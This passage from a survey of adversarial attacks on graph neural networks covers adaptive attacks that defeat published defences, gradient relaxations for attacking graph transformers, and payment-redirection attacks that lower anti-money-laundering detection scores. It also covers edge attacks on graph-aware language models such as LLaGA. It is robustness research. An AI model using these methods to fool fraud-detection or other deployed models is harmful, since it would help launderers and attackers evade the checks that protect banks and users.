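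In global attacks on Cora ML, these flips reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% under poisoning and 9% under evasion, although the attacker could change at most 5% of the edges. Across all seven defences, adaptive attacks lowered the robustness score by 40% on average compared with reused flips. For global attacks, this score adds up how far a defence's accuracy exceeds that of a network that ignores the edges, over all budgets until the two are equal. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, but it was smaller than originally reported.

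The comparison favoured the defences. Before the tests, the researchers tuned both the defences and the GCN to better withstand adaptive attacks. Many researchers have also developed attacks specifically for the GCN, so a future attack is more likely to lower the defences' scores than the GCN's. The main tests covered only two small citation networks, but a similar experiment on ogbn-arxiv, using a filter like Jaccard-GCN's but designed for continuous features, had the same outcome. The filter helped against reused flips, but under an adaptive PR-BCD attack the filtered model did slightly worse than a plain GCN.

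PGD was nearly always the strongest global attack on a fixed model. For poisoning, the researchers combined PGD with Metattack's gradients through training to create Meta-PGD, which can revise its early choices and was slightly more successful than Metattack overall. They describe the alternating attack by Xu and colleagues as weaker than reusing flips from an evasion attack. For single targets, the best method was usually a greedy search that measured the true effect of every flip at the target or its neighbours, with PGD close behind.

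In 15 of 16 comparisons of global attacks, the attack designed for a model damaged it more than any attack designed for another model. Flips found by attacking ProGNN often worked well against other models, so the researchers published their altered graphs as a quick first test for new defences. Passing this test proves little, because SVD-GCN would have partly passed a version that left out the graphs made to attack it.

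Evaluation practice has changed only partly since then. Ngo and colleagues cite this work but exclude attacks designed against specific defences from their 2026 benchmark, arguing that real attackers rarely know which defence they face. With one flip on Cora, PR-BCD run on a fixed surrogate fooled 32.1% of targets on a GCN and 8.1% on GNNGuard. They report only marginal differences when PR-BCD attacked the defended model directly. That is weak evidence of robustness if the attack left GNNGuard's cut-off in place, because the cut-off can suppress the gradients the attack uses.

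*RGDM* (2026), which defends a model by adding synthetic structure to its training graph, does include an adaptive test. The attacker runs Metattack on the graph after the defence has added its structure, and changes 25% of the edges. The defence still improved accuracy significantly on every dataset. *GPromptShield* (2026) gives a general reason why earlier defences failed: most look for one property that distinguishes false edges from real ones, so an attacker can evade them the same way it evades Jaccard-GCN's filter.

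### Models that read distances, walks and eigenvectors

In a graph transformer, each node takes a weighted average over all the other nodes, whether or not it shares an edge with them, using learned weights called attention. Attention alone ignores the edges, so most graph transformers add positional encodings, numbers that describe where each node sits in the graph. Some of these encodings have no meaning when an edge has a fractional weight, such as 0.3.

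Foth and colleagues built attacks for five graph transformers by giving each one a relaxed version that accepts fractional edges. They set three requirements for it:

1. On any graph with whole edges, it should give the same output as the original model.
2. Its output should change continuously as edge weights change, and should have a gradient almost everywhere.
3. It should not need much more time or memory than the original.

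Graphormer learns one number b for each shortest-path distance and adds it to the attention score of every pair of nodes at that distance. It has these numbers only for whole distances, but edges with fractional weights can create distances in between. The relaxation therefore treats an edge of weight a as having length 1/a, finds the shortest paths, and interpolates between the values of b for the two nearest whole distances. For example, if two nodes are two steps apart and the attacker adds an edge of weight 0.8 between them, their distance becomes 1.25 and the relaxed model uses 0.75b₁ + 0.25b₂. An edge of weight 1 has length 1 and an absent edge has infinite length, which satisfies the first requirement.

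This relaxation is little help in finding useful additions at the start of a search. In a connected graph, a new edge with a tiny weight is so long that no shortest path uses it, so the distances stay the same and provide no gradient. Deletions do get a gradient, because weakening an edge immediately lengthens the path between its two ends. Graphormer also encodes each node's degree, and interpolating between whole-number degrees gives a gradient for additions too.

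Random walks need no special treatment. GRIT encodes the probability that a walk from one node reaches another after a given number of steps. If a node has two neighbours and the attacker adds a third edge with weight w, the walk moves to each old neighbour with probability 1/(2 + w) and to the new one with probability w/(2 + w). As w goes from 0 to 1, the probability of moving to each old neighbour falls smoothly from 1/2 to 1/3.

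The hardest case is the Laplacian, the matrix I − D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2), where D holds the node degrees. Two of the transformers, SAN and GPS, use its eigenvectors as coordinates for the nodes. The matrix changes smoothly with the edge weights, but its eigenvectors can jump. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix has the eigenvalue 1 twice, and software may return (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 as its eigenvectors. Raising the bottom-right entry even slightly changes the eigenvectors to (1, 0) and (0, 1).

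Foth and colleagues avoid differentiating through the eigenvectors by using a first-order approximation. If the attack changes the Laplacian by δL, then

$$\lambda_i' \approx \lambda_i + u_i^\top \delta L\, u_i, \qquad u_i' \approx u_i + \sum_{j:\,\lambda_j \neq \lambda_i} \frac{u_j^\top\, \delta L\, u_i}{\lambda_i - \lambda_j}\, u_j$$

where uᵢ is the eigenvector for the eigenvalue λᵢ. Take a matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 2 and eigenvectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and suppose the attack changes both off-diagonal entries from 0 to 0.1. The formula turns (1, 0) into (1, −0.1), and the true direction is (1, −0.099). If the eigenvalues are 1 and 1.01, the formula gives (1, −10), while the true direction is (1, −0.95). The approximation is therefore poor when eigenvalues are close together.

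When eigenvalues repeat, the attack chooses eigenvectors of the clean graph that change continuously under the current perturbation. In the identity example, it would start from (1, 0) and (0, 1). Foth and colleagues also tried separating the eigenvalues slightly and using ordinary backpropagation, which worked about as well. The first-order formula meets their first requirement only on the clean graph, since a whole edge flip is too large a change for it to be exact.

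SAN also applies separate attention to pairs with and without an edge. The relaxed model includes every pair in both calculations and adds log p to each attention score, where p is the edge's weight in the first calculation and 1 minus that weight in the second. Because attention exponentiates the scores, this multiplies each pair's contribution by p before normalisation. If a node has three neighbours with equal scores and gains a fourth with the same score but p = 0.5, each old neighbour gets 2/7 of the attention and the new one gets 1/7. The same method works for Polynormer, which has no positional encodings but uses attention over neighbours.

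### How fragile graph transformers are

Foth and colleagues ran PR-BCD on the relaxed models and measured the damage on the original ones. Each CLUSTER graph is synthetic and has about 117 nodes in six clusters, and the model assigns each node to its cluster. A 1% budget allows about 20 flips. Politifact and gossipcop are collections of retweet trees, which the model classifies as real or fake news. The attacker adds retweets to these trees by real users taken from other trees, with a budget of 10%. The table gives the accuracy under the strongest combination of relaxations.

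| Dataset | Model | Clean | Random changes | Adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLUSTER | Graphormer | 77.9% | 66.5% | 46.8% |
| CLUSTER | GRIT | 79.0% | 69.1% | 44.1% |
| CLUSTER | SAN | 76.1% | 65.7% | 53.9% |
| politifact | Graphormer | 92.0% | 85.0% | 66.5% |
| politifact | GRIT | 98.0% | 76.0% | 34.5% |
| politifact | SAN | 86.0% | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| gossipcop | Graphormer | 98.0% | 61.5% | 38.0% |
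| gossipcop | GRIT | 84.0% | 82.0% | 73.5% |
| gossipcop | SAN | 98.0% | 87.5% | 89.5% |

Part of the damage on CLUSTER reflects how fragile the task is. Only one node in each cluster has a label, and most of the flips involved those nodes. When the researchers protected the labelled nodes' edges, GRIT's accuracy under attack rose from 44.1% to 65.3%.

SAN looks robust on the news data, but on gossipcop the adaptive attack did slightly less damage than random changes, so the attack may be weak there. On Reddit Threads, a collection of discussion graphs, edge flips computed on a GCN also damaged SAN more than the adaptive attack did. Foth and colleagues suggest that the eigenvector approximation may add noise to the gradients. Using several relaxations at once sometimes gave a weaker attack than using one.

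Adding users requires one more relaxation, because a user who joins the tree through half an edge should count as only part of a node. The attack estimates each new node's probability of being connected and scales its influence accordingly. Under attack, GRIT's accuracy on politifact was 34.5% with this step and 54.5% without it.

Whether the transformers are more robust than older models depends on the data. With small budgets on CLUSTER, they were more robust than message-passing GNNs, but on the news data a GCN was considerably more robust than some of them. On both news collections, however, adversarial training made Graphormer, one of the most fragile models, much more robust than a GCN trained in the same way. The GCN hardly benefited from the training. This fits the earlier results for GPRGNN, another model that can learn how much to rely on its edges. Adversarial training takes a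 lot of computation because the model has to recompute its positional encodings for every altered graph.

### Several payments between the same two accounts

Banks look for money laundering in networks where accounts are nodes and payments are edges. Two accounts may exchange many payments, each with its own amount and date. An adjacency matrix has only one entry per pair of accounts, so an attacker can't use it to change one payment and leave the others alone. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) uses laundering datasets in which more than 91% of payments are between pairs of accounts with several payments in the same direction.

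Their attack relaxes an incidence matrix instead, which has a row for each account and a column for each payment. A column contains −1 for the sender, +1 for the receiver and 0 for everyone else. The attacker may redirect a payment to a new receiver but can't change its sender. In the relaxed column for payment j,

$$\hat B_{ij} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } i \text{ is the sender} \\ 1 - p_j & \text{if } i \text{ is the original receiver} \\ p_j\, Q_{ji} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

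where pⱼ is the probability of redirecting the payment and Qⱼᵢ is the probability that account i is then the new receiver. If pⱼ is 0.4 and the two candidates have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the original receiver gets 0.6 of the payment and the candidates get 0.3 and 0.1. A second payment between the same accounts has its own column and can stay as it is.

The rest of the attack closely follows PGD on edges. The gradient adjusts both p and Q, and the budget limits the sum of p. The test graphs have 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments, so a full Q would have around 400 million entries. The attack therefore uses a version of PR-BCD adapted to work on a random block of payments and possible receivers.

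They also penalised changes in the number of cycles of two or three payments, which a bank might monitor. A small penalty greatly reduced these changes but weakened the attack by less than one percentage point.

The detection score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100% if the model ranks every true case above every false one. On synthetic graphs with 11 kinds of patterns, the average score fell from 99% to 80% when the attacker redirected 10% of the payments. The score for cycles of five or six payments fell from almost perfect to below 60%, while some other patterns were much less affected. After adversarial training, the average was about 88% under attack and still near 99% on clean graphs. Training against attacks that redirected only 0.5% of payments gave most of the benefit.

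A second experiment used IBM's simulated banking data and a more realistic attacker, who could redirect only illicit payments, and only to other criminal accounts. This largely avoids the earlier question of whether an attack changes the correct label, because a redirected payment between two criminal accounts is still illicit. The attack reduced the detection score by up to a fifth of its original value, but by less than 5% when the attacker redirected no more than 5% of the illicit payments. Adversarial training limited the loss to about what random redirection caused on the undefended model, even when the attacker redirected half of the illicit payments. The attacker still had full knowledge of the model, which a real money launderer is unlikely to have.

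### Models that combine text and edges

Some recent models use a language model to turn each node's text into a vector, then pass the vectors to a GNN. Ma and colleagues designed GraphTextack, the evolutionary attack mentioned earlier, for such models. They avoided gradients mainly because their attacker can only query the model and because, they argue, gradients can't pass through the text encoder.

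The first reason is enough on its own, but the second is overstated. A text encoder is a neural network, so gradients pass through it to the vectors that represent words. Only the choice of words is discrete, and HotFlip, one of the attacks in their comparison, uses such gradients to choose changes to text. Edges also enter the model after the text encoder, so an attacker with access to the GNN can compute gradients for them without involving the encoder.

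GraphTextack adds nodes before the model's owner trains it:

1. Create random candidates for a new node. Each has a set of edges and a class, and takes its features from an existing node that the model assigns to that class.
2. Add each candidate to the graph and measure how much the model's confidence changes at nodes up to two edges away. Add a bonus for a high PageRank.
3. Keep the best candidates, combine their edges, make random changes and repeat.
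4. Add the winner to the graph and start on the next node.

The score counts any change in confidence, even if the model becomes more certain of a correct answer. The table gives accuracy after the attacker added 5% new nodes. AFGSM, one of the competing attacks, is an approximate fast gradient sign method that adds nodes and relies on a surrogate model.

| Dataset | Clean | GraphTextack | AFGSM | Best other attack |
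| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 81.0% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 62.6% |
| PubMed | 71.7% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 43.1% |
| WikiCS | 76.3% | 61.4% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 75.4% | 66.6% | 68.8% | 66.7% |
| Products (sample) | 83.5% | 69.1% | 70.3% | 69.5% |

GraphTextack lowered accuracy a lot, but it never beat the best other attack by much more than one point, and on WikiCS it came second. AFGSM, which is derived from an image attack, was within about two points on every dataset. On Cora, the best other attack was a version of Nettack adapted to add nodes. PR-BCD did much worse, leaving accuracy on Cora at 74.8%, but it could only change edges between existing nodes, so we can learn little about gradients from its result.

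Like the attacks in the previous section, GraphTextack depended much more on the model's outputs than on a purely structural measure. On WikiCS, removing the confidence score raised accuracy under attack from 61.4% to 66.8%, while removing PageRank raised it only to 62.0%. Without combining candidates, accuracy rose to 64.4%.

Edge flips designed for GNNs also work on models in which a language model makes the final prediction. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Olatunji, Boenisch and colleagues (2025) tested Nettack and Metattack on two such models, changing 10% of the edges. When the edges were changed after training, Metattack lowered the accuracy of one of the models, LLaGA, from 89% to 44% on Cora and from 90% to 73% on PubMed.

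When the researchers altered the graph before training instead, LLaGA still reached 79% on Cora and 89% on PubMed. In the original Metattack experiments on a GCN, nearly all the harm came from the trained weights. LLaGA trains only a small network that translates the graph for its frozen language model, so poisoned data may have less to corrupt.

LLaGA also has a weakness that attacks on ordinary GNNs don't target. It describes each node's surroundings in a fixed-length sequence, using placeholders when the node has too few neighbours. Olatunji and colleagues linked such nodes to distant nodes with many edges, which then took the placeholders' positions. On Cora, this lowered the trained model's accuracy from 89% to 30% without using gradients.
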